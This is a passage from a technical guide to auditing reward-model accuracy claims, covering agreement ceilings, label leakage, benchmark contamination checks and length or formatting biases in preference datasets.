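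Let $m$ be the share of annotators who would side with the majority on a given pair. The best predictor is right on that pair with probability $m$. Two randomly chosen annotators agree with probability $m^2+(1-m)^2$. It helps to write both in terms of the majority's lead, $d=2m-1$, which runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous verdict:

$$m=\frac{1+d}{2},\qquad m^2+(1-m)^2=\frac{1+d^2}{2}.$$

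Averaging over all pairs gives the ceiling $c$ and the agreement rate $a$:

$$c=\frac{1+\mathbb E[d]}{2},\qquad a=\frac{1+\mathbb E[d^2]}{2}.$$

The agreement rate therefore fixes the average of $d^2$, which is $2a-1$, while the ceiling depends on the average of $d$. Since $d$ lies between 0 and 1, its average can't be below the average of its square, nor above the square root of that average. This gives the range

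$$a\;\le\; c\;\le\;\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

The ceiling is at the bottom of the range if annotators are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair, and at the top if the majority share is the same for every pair. Real datasets lie in between. For example, if majority shares are spread evenly from 50% to 100%, annotators agree 67% of the time and the ceiling is 75%. The possible range for that agreement rate is 67% to 79%.

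*TripScore* (2025), a study of automated scoring for travel plans, assumes that annotators are equally likely to disagree on every item. With three possible verdicts, it converts 71.7% agreement between annotators into a ceiling of 83.9%. With two verdicts, its formula gives the top of the range above. *AI-Driven Review Systems* (2024) proves a looser bound on how often the average annotator matches the correct label, about $\sqrt a$ for a large panel. At 73% agreement, that bound is 0.854, compared with 0.839 from the two-verdict formula.

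*TripScore* also estimates how often a model matches the underlying verdict, given how often it matches individual annotators. If $r$ is the top of the ceiling range and $s$ the measured accuracy, then with two verdicts the model matches the majority on a share $t$ of pairs, where

$$t=\frac{s-(1-r)}{2r-1}.$$

The table applies both formulas to the best model in Case A, which scored 0.72 without the added features and 0.83 with them.

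| Agreement between annotators | Lowest ceiling | Highest ceiling | Match with majority implied by 0.72 | Match with majority implied by 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.63 | 0.755 | 93% | Impossible |
| 73% | 0.73 | 0.84 | 82% | 99% |
| 76% | 0.76 | 0.86 | 81% | 96% |

An accuracy of 0.83 requires annotators to agree with each other at least 71.8% of the time, even in the most favorable case, where all pairs are equally contested. If they agree 73% of the time, the four features would have to cut the share of pairs on which the model disagrees with the majority from 18% to about 1%.

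### Whether 0.83 is possible on HH-RLHF

Bai and colleagues report average agreement of about 63% and call it poor compared with similar projects. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites 76% agreement on summaries for one of those projects and 73% on general instructions for another. It also finds that paired responses in HH-RLHF resemble each other much more than those in UltraFeedback, another preference dataset. Similar responses are harder to choose between, so a low agreement rate is believable.

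The 63% agreement rate would put the ceiling at 0.755 or less, and so rule out 0.83, if it measured agreement among the crowdworkers who labelled the data. But it measures agreement between those crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers. If the two groups have different standards, crowdworkers could agree with each other far more often than with the researchers, and the upper bound would not hold. The lower bound of 0.63 would still hold, because no one can match the crowdworkers more often than the best predictor does.

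The sample also had only about 320 pairs, so the 95% margin of error is roughly 5 points either way. If agreement were 68%, the ceiling could be at most 0.80. Bai and colleagues also suspect that the sample was unrepresentative, because their model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

A third complication is that the crowdworkers who chose between the replies also wrote the prompts, and at one stage roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the data. A model might learn to recognise a worker's writing style and predict that worker's preferences, which would let it exceed an accuracy ceiling calculated for a randomly chosen annotator.

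These caveats leave room for a ceiling above 0.755, so the 63% agreement rate does not prove that 0.83 is wrong. Still, reaching 0.83 would require crowdworkers to agree with each other at least 9 points more often than they agreed with the researchers, unless the model can tell individual crowdworkers apart. It would also require the model to make almost no other errors. This is unlikely enough to justify a search for leakage. If two new annotators, recruited in the same way as the originals, labeled a few hundred test pairs, the results would give a much better estimate of the ceiling.

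### When a model can exceed the ceiling

The derivation assumes that the test label comes from one annotator, that annotators come from the same population and choose independently once they have read the text, and that the predictor's only input is the text. Features computed from the text, including predicted gaze, therefore can't raise the ceiling.

Features measured on the annotator may raise accuracy above the ceiling for text-only predictors. If annotators split 50–50 on a pair, no predictor can beat 50% from the text, but a recording of where a particular annotator looked, or a list of that annotator's past choices, may reveal which side they took. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) accordingly limits its ceiling to models that use the same kind of input and predict the same population of annotators. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety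 Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) similarly notes that, for ratings of how safe streets look, a ceiling estimated from one group of participants bounds agreement only with that group.

Annotators' choices may also depend on things other than the text. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many annotations don't reflect a stable preference and can shift with wording or the order of presentation. If annotators see the responses in the same order and favour whichever comes first, they will agree more often than the text alone can explain. The true ceiling on accuracy from the text alone may then be lower than the agreement rate, and a feature that happens to encode the order could raise accuracy above that ceiling.

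Test labels that combine several votes have a higher accuracy ceiling, because averaging removes some of the individual variation. The single-annotator formula doesn't apply to HelpSteer2, which uses several annotators per response, or to RewardBench, where people have checked the preferred answers. The accuracies in Case B are below any plausible ceiling anyway.

Auditors should also check how a paper calculated its ceiling. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences, uses 0.741, the average share of a five-person panel that sided with its majority. Five people flipping coins would score 0.69 on this measure, because a majority always includes at least three of them. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) shows that such figures can mislead. On recordings from commercial speech systems, listeners agreed with the majority verdict 76.4%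 of the time on pairs with a clear majority. But when the study split the fifteen listeners for each pair into random halves, the two halves' majorities agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement between separate people or groups is a safer starting point for calculating the ceiling.

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) notes that ceilings are themselves estimates, so a model may exceed one because of sampling error. The emotion study has a sensible rule for larger excesses. It estimates the ceiling from half of each item's annotators and tests the classifier against the other half. If the classifier beats the ceiling by more than the confidence interval allows, the study treats this as a sign of an underestimated ceiling, leaked test labels or mismatched procedures, never of superhuman performance. *TASTE* similarly treats any accuracy above 0.78 on its data as suspect.

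### Why software estimates of label noise are a poor substitute

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated label noise with Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF, 48% of SHP, and between 1.4% and 6.1% of three other datasets.

If 39% of HH-RLHF's labels were wrong, a perfect model would score only 61% on test labels with the same error rate, but text-only reward models score around 70%. The estimate that 48% of SHP's labels are wrong also conflicts with measured results. At that error rate, the text could supply at most about 0.045 bits of information about the label, even if the errors were concentrated on pairs whose labels are coin flips, but Zhang and colleagues measured 0.117 bits with a small language model.

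A likely explanation is that Pan and colleagues applied Cleanlab to single responses. They list 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF, exactly twice the number of training pairs, and their method gives each response its own label. A good response that lost to a better one then looks mislabelled, even though the annotator ranked the pair correctly. The 39% may therefore mostly measure how hard it is to judge a response without seeing the alternative. It shouldn't be used to calculate a ceiling or excuse a low baseline.

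Noise in the training labels lowers accuracy less than one might expect. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF, four reward models kept between 79% and 93% of their best accuracy. A feature that helps a model learn despite noisy training labels can therefore raise accuracy only by a limited amount, while noise in the test labels limits every model's accuracy equally.

### Comparing a feature's separation with its gain

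If an added feature carries a lot of information about preferences, its values will often differ between chosen and rejected responses. In Case A they hardly do. For a yes-or-no feature such as refusal, the published rates are enough to calculate its accuracy when used alone. Suppose that only the chosen response refuses in a share $b$ of pairs, and only the rejected one in a share $c$. A rule that always favours refusals, or always disfavours them, and flips a coin when both responses are alike scores

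$$\frac12+\frac{|b-c|}{2}.$$

The difference $b-c$ equals the difference between the two overall refusal rates. Both rates are about 72–73%, so refusal alone would give an accuracy of about 50.5% at most. Yet adding refusal to the text input raised accuracy by 2 points.

Adding similarity to the prompt as an input raised accuracy by 5 points, although its distribution is nearly the same for chosen and rejected responses. That overlap does not rule out a gain of this size, because similarity varies a lot between prompts. If the chosen response always scored 0.01 higher than the rejected one, the two distributions would look identical, but similarity would predict every label. The auditor needs the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher similarity. Oprea and Bâra plot differences within pairs only for length, and most of those are close to zero.

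Their descriptive figures may also understate how much the features differ. The dataset stores each response together with the conversation before it, which is the same for both responses in a pair. All six final replies in the examples they print are shorter than 400 characters, but they report an average response length of 956. If they measured whole conversations, the shared text would make the two responses' refusal, toxicity and similarity values look closer than they are for the final replies alone. Measuring whole conversations would also explain why nearly three-quarters of the responses count as refusals.

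Oprea and Bâra's explanation that weak features become useful in combination is possible in principle, and it could apply to HH-RLHF. Refusing is usually the better reply to a request for help with a crime and the worse reply to a request for a recipe. Suppose annotators preferred the refusal in 70% of the crime pairs and 30% of the recipe pairs, and both kinds of pair were equally common. Refusals would then be equally common among chosen and rejected replies, but a model that also had the type of request as an input could use refusal to get 70% of those pairs right.

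But the text-only model also receives the request and can detect whether the reply refuses. An interaction with the text could let a feature with no overall separation predict preferences, but that doesn't explain why a model trained on 160,800 pairs would fail to learn the same pattern from the text. The formula also limits how the features can combine, because it multiplies each feature by entries of the text vector but never by another feature.

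Three inexpensive tests would help decide whether interactions explain the gain:

- Measure each feature's separation within pairs, using only the final reply, and do so separately for the helpfulness and harmlessness data, which Bai and colleagues collected as two datasets. For refusal, the interaction argument predicts clear separation in both, in opposite directions.
- Retrain the model without the interaction term. Most of the gain should disappear. If it survives, the features must be helping in another way, for example by correcting a bias in the text score.
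- List the test pairs whose order changes when the model gets similarity as an input. A 5-point gain means that it corrected about 430 more pairs than it spoiled. If the gain comes from interactions, the corrected pairs should fall into recognisable kinds of request where similarity consistently favours one side.

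## Finding leakage of labels and test items

Leakage can raise the accuracy of any reward model, but it creates a gain only if it helps the model with the added feature more than the text-only baseline. If both models start from the same contaminated checkpoint, both scores rise and the gap between them may stay the same or shrink. An auditor should therefore start with what is unique to the model with the added feature: the feature itself, the code that attaches it to each response, and any other model that produced it.

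### Features made with knowledge of the label

Suppose a team asks a language model to explain why the chosen response is better, then gives the explanation to the reward model as an input. The explanation will favour the chosen response even if its reasons are poor, because the prompt revealed which response was chosen. That label isn't available in real use, so the accuracy gain disappears.

Ratings and votes leak the label when they define it, as the helpfulness ratings do in HelpSteer2. The source of the labels is less obvious in Magpie, a family of synthetic datasets. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) reports that a reward model called ArmoRM scored five responses to each Magpie prompt, and the highest and lowest scorers became the chosen and rejected responses. Adding an ArmoRM score as an input feature would therefore seem to improve accuracy greatly on held-out Magpie pairs,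 because ArmoRM scores determined their labels.

User profiles leak labels if they summarise the choices under test. Leaving out only the pair being scored doesn't fix this. If a user picked the longer response in 6 of 10 pairs, the profile built from the other nine shows 5 out of 9 when the user picked the longer response in the scored pair, and 6 out of 9 when they picked the shorter one. A model that sees several of this user's pairs can learn to infer the label from that difference. Building the profile only from earlier choices avoids the problem.

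### Measuring how much an explanation gives away

Researchers have tried to separate useful content in written explanations from disguised answers. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how much an explanation helps an observer, the language model T5-Base, predict another model's answer to a question. They randomly hid either the question or the explanation during the observer's training so that it could make predictions from both or from either one alone.

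In their terms, an explanation leaks if the observer can predict the answer from the explanation without the question. Within each group of explanations, let $G$ be the observer's accuracy with the question and explanation minus its accuracy with the question alone. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) gives the two groups equal weight, however many explanations leak:

$$\mathrm{LAS}=\frac{G_{\text{leaking}}+G_{\text{non-leaking}}}{2}.$$

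Adjusting for leakage can reverse a result. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the observer reached 81.1% accuracy with explanations that a model wrote from the question alone, and 92.3% with explanations that a matching model wrote with its answer in view. But the second model's explanations had a LAS of −1.3 points, with a 95% interval of about ±4 points. Human explanations gave slightly lower accuracy, 90.1%, and a LAS of 14.7 points.

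An auditor can apply the same calculation to critiques of preference pairs. Suppose a classifier that sees only the critique picks the chosen response in 900 of 1,000 test pairs. The text-only baseline scores 70% on both these 900 leaking pairs and the other 100. Adding the critique raises accuracy to 95% on the leaking pairs and lowers it to 40% on the others. The reported gain would be 19.5 points, but LAS would be −2.5.

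A high leak rate doesn't prove that the writer saw the label. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 85% of human explanations leak on one dataset and 97% on another, and they don't regard this as a fault. A critic who correctly spots a wrong date also reveals the verdict. The automatic test also misses leaks. T5 classed 214 of 600 sampled explanations as non-leaking, but human experts could guess the answer from 87 of those 214.

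Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, set out to give no credit to explanations that only restate the answer. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh, a sentence saying that mushrooms stay fresh in the refrigerator contains the answer but no reason. REV compares the real explanation $r$ with such a restatement $b$, using the conditional form of usable information:

$$\mathrm{REV}=\log g[r,b](y)-\log g'[b](y).$$

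Here $g$ and $g'$ are models trained to predict the answer $y$, with and without the explanation. A score of zero means the explanation adds nothing to the restatement, and a negative score means it makes the answer less likely.

Both measures can fail when the leak is blatant. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested them on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions with relevant facts written by people. It either added a sentence that states the answer or replaced the facts altogether. In the table, "plain usable information" means the information an explanation adds to the question, with no correction for leakage.

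| Measure | Human facts | Facts plus answer | Restated question and answer | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain usable information | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| LAS | 0.024 | Undefined | 0.131 | Undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

LAS is undefined when every explanation leaks, because the non-leaking group is empty. REV fails because its baseline already contains the answer, so a good explanation can add little. To fix these problems, Jiang and colleagues propose RORA, which uses a small classifier to find the words that reveal the answer. A language model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, and a predictor then trains on all the versions with a penalty for relying on the rewritten parts.

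RORA is useful when an auditor cannot regenerate the explanations. If a language model wrote the critiques, rerunning it without showing it the label is simpler and more convincing.

### When storage order gives away the answer

Preference datasets usually store chosen responses in one column and rejected responses in another. A text-only baseline that scores one response at a time isn't given the column, so the column can't leak the label to it. However, the code that prepares the added feature may leak the label into that feature.

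Suppose that 72% of chosen responses and 73% of rejected ones are refusals, close to the rates in Case A. The feature is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and a programmer centres it by subtracting each column's average. A refusal then gets 0.28 in the chosen column and 0.27 in the rejected column, while other responses get −0.72 and −0.73. Whenever both responses refuse or neither does, the chosen response's value is 0.01 higher. The centred feature alone would predict about 80% of labels, even if the two responses in a pair refused independently of each other. Subtracting the same average from both columns would reduce that to at most 50.5%.

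An error like this would explain large gains from features that barely differ between chosen and rejected responses. Oprea and Bâra don't describe any scaling of their features or link to code, so readers can't rule it out. Some evidence counts against this version of the error. Refusal would leak the label most clearly because it has only two values, yet it produced the smallest gain of the four features. A reward model would also need a large weight to exploit a difference of 0.01 alongside the text score.

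The order of the responses matters more when a critic or judge reads both together. If the chosen response always comes first, a critic that always prefers the first response will be right every time. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) removed this cue in *Skywork-Reward-V2* by shuffling the two responses when they had language models label pairs.

Evaluation code can also inflate accuracy. Many functions that return the position of the highest score return the first position when scores are tied. If the chosen response is always first, a model gets full credit for every tie.

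### Test prompts in the training data

Oprea and Bâra report no duplicate rows in HH-RLHF. Each row contains a whole preference pair, so a search for duplicate rows misses the same prompt with different responses, or the same conversation one turn later. Finding these requires searching for shared passages.

The best-documented case involves Skywork's preference dataset of about 80,000 pairs, which Liu and colleagues used to train the reward model that topped the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024. About 28,000 of the pairs came from Magpie Ultra. The Magpie method gives a chatbot only the opening of a chat template, so the chatbot writes a user's request and then answers it. Contamination seemed unlikely because nobody supplies the prompts.

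Nathan Lambert, who led the work on RewardBench, described the overlap in a GitHub note, *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. His script broke every prompt into sequences of 7 to 13 consecutive words, called n-grams, and flagged any training prompt that shared a sequence with a test prompt. It found matches for 673 RewardBench prompts, or 23% of the benchmark. Of these, 233 were maths problems and 297 were coding problems in six programming languages. Lambert suspected that Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B, the model that generated the Magpie Ultra dataset, on some of the same prompts. He released a cleaned dataset and flagged the models known to have been trained on the original.

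Liu and colleagues then removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs to create version 0.2. They also ran the script on two other popular training sets.

| Training set | RewardBench prompts with a match | Matching prompts in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 80K, version 0.1 | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, version 0.2 | 460 | 445 |
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |

Version 0.2 has 92% fewer matching training prompts, but 460 RewardBench prompts still have a match. These matches are scattered across the other parts of the dataset, and Liu and colleagues consider them probably harmless. An auditor should ask for both the number of matching training prompts and the number of benchmark prompts with a match, because one can fall sharply while the other stays high.

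Removing the overlap did not lower the scores. After retraining on version 0.2, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 92.5 to 93.1 on RewardBench and the 27-billion-parameter model from 93.8 to 94.3. Their scores on reasoning, the category with the maths and coding problems, rose by 0.5 and 2.0 points respectively. Removing every remaining match made almost no further difference.

The likely reason is that the training data shared prompts with RewardBench but not labels. The training pairs had different responses, ranked by ArmoRM, so a model could memorise them without learning which of RewardBench's responses was correct. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with the benchmark's. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because they used a small validation set to choose when to stop the new training runs and report no repeated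 runs. Still, it shows that an auditor can't tell how much a score is inflated from a count of matching prompts.

### What the JudgeBench string test can show

The strongest second-generation Skywork model, an 8-billion-parameter model, beat every earlier reward model in the comparison on all seven benchmarks, often by a wide margin. Its training set wasn't available, so Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, looked for signs of memorisation in the model's behaviour instead.

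JudgeBench is a benchmark of response pairs in which one answer is correct. Its knowledge section has 154 multiple-choice questions, all of which end with an instruction to write the letter of the answer five times in a row after answering. The repeated letters are redundant because the response also gives the letter once. Wang deleted the instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the responses, then scored the pairs again.

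| Skywork reward model | Original accuracy (%) | After removal (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, V2, 40 million pairs | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, V2, 26 million pairs | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, V2, 26 million pairs | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, version 0.1 | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, version 0.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The 40-million-pair model lost 21 items and fell below the otherwise similar model trained on 26 million pairs. The extra pairs came from material that Liu and colleagues had discarded and then reused with reversed labels. The result suggests that the model learned something specific to JudgeBench's format from these pairs.

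The drop in accuracy doesn't prove that JudgeBench items were in the training data. All five models lost accuracy, including one trained on data from September 2024, around or before the time JudgeBench appeared. Part of the drop therefore probably comes from the edit itself. Reward models usually take their score from the end of the response, where a string of one repeated letter is likely to be, and the repetition makes the final answer easier to find. A model that is better at checking final answers might rely on the string more without having seen the benchmark. The test is also small. Even without the edit, Wang's accuracy for the Llama model trained on 26 million pairs is three items lower than the figure Liu and colleagues report.

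Wang also suspected an interaction with the base model, because Llama 3.1 beat the newer Qwen3 by 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench, supposedly after training on the same data. Those gaps match the published scores only if the Llama model is the version trained on 40 million pairs. When both models are trained on the same 26 million pairs, the gaps are 10.2 and 6.6 points. These are still large, but they could also occur because Llama 3.1 is a better base model for this purpose.

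Liu and colleagues report that they removed every training pair that shared a sequence of 13 words with the first user message of any benchmark item, using the script from Lambert's note. This rule is looser than the 7-word rule for version 0.2. They later searched both prompts and responses for sequences of 5 to 13 words. A large language model reviewed the matches and found no real contamination among the new ones. They also report that about 23% of the matches in the first search were false alarms, and that they allowed no overlap in the human-verified data.

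This account makes verbatim copying unlikely, but as Wang points out, word matching can miss a paraphrased prompt or a multiple-choice question with reordered options. The string test and the word search therefore don't contradict each other. Rewording the 154 questions and shuffling their options would help distinguish memorisation of the items from dependence on the string.

### Checkpoints and feature models that have seen the test set

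A team can keep its own training and test data apart and still inherit contamination from a model it downloads. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data, so one contaminated dataset can affect many later results.

The best model in Case A began as a public reward model, OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), whose model card includes HH-RLHF in the training data. OpenAssistant made validation splits only for datasets that lacked one. HH-RLHF comes with a test split, so OpenAssistant probably used that for validation and trained on the rest. If so, the test labels may have influenced the choice of checkpoint, but the model never trained on them.

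The model's accuracy suggests that it did not memorise the test labels. If it had, it should score much higher than the 69.25% given in *Reward model trained from human feedback*, a copy of the model card. Contamination of the checkpoint also wouldn't explain the gain, because the models with and without the features both started from it. DeBERTa-v3-base, a general language model with no preference training, still gained 8 points from the features.

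Contamination is a bigger concern in the model that produces the feature, because it affects only one side of the comparison. For example, a team might use an existing reward model's score as an added feature on RewardBench. If that reward model had trained on the test pairs, its score would leak the labels to the feature model but not to the baseline.

In Case A, the toxicity classifier and the embedding model were trained for other tasks, so they are unlikely to have leaked preference labels. Oprea and Bâra don't explain how they detected refusals, so the refusal feature still needs checking. In Case B, the gaze networks were trained on recordings of people reading. Meta may have tuned Llama 3 Instruct on some of the test material, but the model's text-only accuracy on HelpSteer2 and RewardBench is near chance, so there is no sign that it memorised the labels.

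### Features computed on text the baseline cannot see

A feature computed from the full text can give a reward model information from text that its input limit cut off. This isn't strictly leakage, because the full text is also available in real use. But the gain then measures accuracy lost to the short input limit, which a longer limit might restore without any added feature.

Oprea and Bâra don't give an input limit. Their longest texts have 10,991 characters, or about 2,700 tokens, and developers often run models like DeBERTa with a limit of 512 tokens. In HH-RLHF the shared conversation comes first and the reply last, so cutting from the end removes the only part that differs within a pair. If the shared conversation fills the whole limit, the text-only model gets two identical inputs and gives them the same score. Oprea and Bâra count a tie as an error, so any feature computed from the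 full replies would correct some of these errors, even if it broke the ties at random.

Ties caused by truncation can't account for the whole 11-point gain. Random tie-breaking corrects half the tied pairs, so 22% of the test set would have to be tied. The text-only model would then need 92% accuracy on the remaining pairs to reach its overall 72%, far above any plausible agreement ceiling. If 10% of pairs were tied, it would need 80% on the rest, and breaking the ties would add 5 points. Truncation could therefore explain a few points at most, unless the features also predict preferences well on the truncated pairs.

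Liu and colleagues trained their second generation of models with a limit of 16,000 tokens, which covers most of their data. If that limit requires too much compute, auditors can keep the comparison fair by calculating the feature from the same shortened text that the baseline receives.

### A check for each route

These checks need the code and the test data, and most also need the scores for individual pairs.

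| Possible leak | Check | Result that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A critique written with knowledge of the label | Have the same critic write new critiques for the training and test pairs, without labels and with the responses in random order, then retrain | The gain shrinks or disappears |
| A profile, rating or vote that contains the label | Remove every input that did not exist before the annotator chose, and build profiles only from earlier choices | The gain shrinks or disappears |
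| Storage order | Swap the two responses in a random half of the test pairs before computing features, and keep track of the correct answers | Accuracy falls, although the texts are the same |
| Test prompts in the training data | Search for shared word sequences and paraphrases, then compare the gain on matched and unmatched test items | The gain is concentrated in the matched items |
| Memorised benchmark format | Remove redundant wording from the test items and score both models again | The feature model loses much more accuracy than the baseline |
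| A contaminated starting checkpoint | Score the test set with the untouched checkpoint, then score new pairs collected in the same way | Accuracy is much higher on the test set |
| A contaminated feature-producing model | Replace it with a similar model trained without the test set | The gain shrinks or disappears |
| Truncation | Compare the gain on pairs above and below the input limit, then compute the feature from the shortened text | The gain is concentrated in the long pairs and shrinks with the shortened text |

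## Known artifacts in preference datasets

The text-only baseline trains on the same pairs as the model with the added feature, so it can learn the same artifacts. An artifact therefore inflates the gain only if the feature makes the artifact easier to use than the text does. To check for this, an auditor needs to know which artifacts a dataset contains, how strong they are, and which features expose them.

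### Response length

Longer answers often contain more information, and an annotator in a hurry may take length as a sign of thoroughness. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this preference for length by applying a rule that always picks the longer response to human judgments of long answers (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack) and synthetic preferences (RLCD). They also trained a reward model on each dataset and measured how its scores correlated with length across eight responses to the same prompt.

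| Dataset | Accuracy of the length rule | Reward model accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Accuracy after balancing | Correlation after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70.0% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80.0% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

On WebGPT and Stack, always choosing the longer response achieves about half of the reward model's accuracy gain over random guessing. Singhal and colleagues balanced the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each size of length difference. Accuracy fell on all three datasets, perhaps partly because the models had fewer pairs to learn from. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length barely changed, so balancing the data doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore length.

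Singhal and colleagues tracked a reward model's confidence on each training pair and found that it stayed near zero for most pairs. The confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favoured the longer response. This suggests that reward models easily learn to use length from the text alone, which limits how much an added length feature can improve accuracy.

The problem persists in newer models. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on version 0.2 of Skywork's dataset and tested it on answers rewritten in plainer or more elaborate styles. It scored 87.6% when the correct answer had the longer or more formatted style, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4% when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* also reports that the longer response wins 56–63% of the time across open preference datasets.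 That range comes from the three datasets in the table above, and the 63% figure is from a synthetic dataset.

For other datasets, average lengths give a rougher picture. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports averages of 192 words for chosen responses and 160 for rejected ones in a set of Chatbot Arena votes, where users compare chatbots. In UltraFeedback the averages are 198 and 175. In HH-RLHF, as Case A showed, they are almost equal. A few very long responses can shift an average, so an auditor should also calculate the accuracy of the length rule.

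A length feature exposes this artifact directly, as does any sequence with one value per token, because the number of values equals the number of tokens. Of the two methods in Case B, only GazeConcat lengthens the input with such a sequence. It gained about as much as GazeAdd on OASST1, which is mild evidence that the extra sequence doesn't help mainly by revealing length. But both methods supply predicted reading times, which have a larger total for longer texts, so both could still reveal length.

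### Lists, bold text and emoji

Formatting makes an answer easier to skim and can make it look more organised than it is. Zhang and colleagues removed a given kind of formatting from responses that contained it and had several models choose between the two versions. They used 200 pairs for each kind of formatting and gave ties half credit, so a model with no preference would choose the formatted version about 50% of the time.

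| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% |
| ArmoRM 8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX 8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 72.0% | 58.0% |

A very small number of pairs can bias a reward model toward lists or bold text. Zhang and colleagues removed all pairs with lists from an UltraFeedback training set, and a reward model trained on the rest chose the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the response with a list always won. That rate rose to 71.5% when the added pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% at 0.7%. In the same test for bold text, adding 0.7% raised the rate at which the model chose the bold version from 57.5% to 88%.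 An artifact can therefore affect the model even when it is too rare to show up in summary statistics.

An imbalance between chosen and rejected responses in the training data doesn't always predict which features a model will favour. Zephyr, which was trained on UltraFeedback, favours exclamation marks, although they appear slightly less often in that dataset's chosen responses (22.5%) than in its rejected ones (24%).

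*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) separates the effect of formatting from that of length. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down the difference between two responses into a few interpretable features, and estimates how each feature affects a response's chance of winning when length is held constant. In Arena votes, headings, lists and bold text raised that chance by 19 percentage points.

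Counts of list markers or asterisks would expose formatting directly, and a token count would expose it indirectly because the symbols are tokens too. Predicted gaze might also expose it, because the gaze networks were trained on data from people reading ordinary text and may predict unusual values for bullets and asterisks.

### Jargon, vagueness and flattery

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five traits: length, structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery. For each trait, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to strengthen the trait, and then rewrote that version to weaken it. The study compared the two rewrites and left out the original answer, so that side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

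Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote became the human preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues calculated two measures for four reward models trained on version 0.2 of Skywork's dataset. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model gives a higher score to the version with more of the trait. Miscalibration is the share in which the version the model scores higher is not the one the human majority chose.

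Reward models chose the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. They chose the vaguer answer in about 61% of pairs and the longer one in 60.1%, while people chose the longer one in 33.7%. The models chose the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, so they did not favor jargon overall, but people chose it in only 20.9%. Reward models chose the more flattering answer less often than people did, while chatbots acting as judges chose it in about 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

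Average miscalibration was 39.4%, and it exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. A model that chose at random with the same 47.5% skew would disagree with people on about 49% of the jargon pairs, so the reward models' choices on jargon were no more useful than random ones.

The human judgments used as the standard are noisy for two of the traits, length and flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues report agreement as the average share of the panel that sided with the majority. By that measure, three people flipping coins would average 75% agreement. Agreement was 71.9% on the length pairs and 74.1% on the flattery pairs; it could fall below 75% because judges could also declare a tie. Agreement on the vagueness pairs was 85.7%, but the researchers judged those themselves.

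Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 training pairs to look for the source of these preferences. When only one response was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, which is within sampling error of an even split unless at least about 500 pairs differed in jargon. They call these labels human preferences, but ArmoRM, a reward model, labelled the Magpie pairs in Skywork's dataset. Some of the imbalance may therefore come from ArmoRM's biases, which training on these labels could pass to other reward models.

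Added features could pick up these traits. Readers dwell on rare words, so predicted reading time should rise with jargon. A flattering reply often repeats the user's wording, which would raise the prompt-response similarity used in Case A. Sentiment scores would also detect flattery, and counts of names and numbers would help detect vagueness.

### Whether annotators really want longer answers

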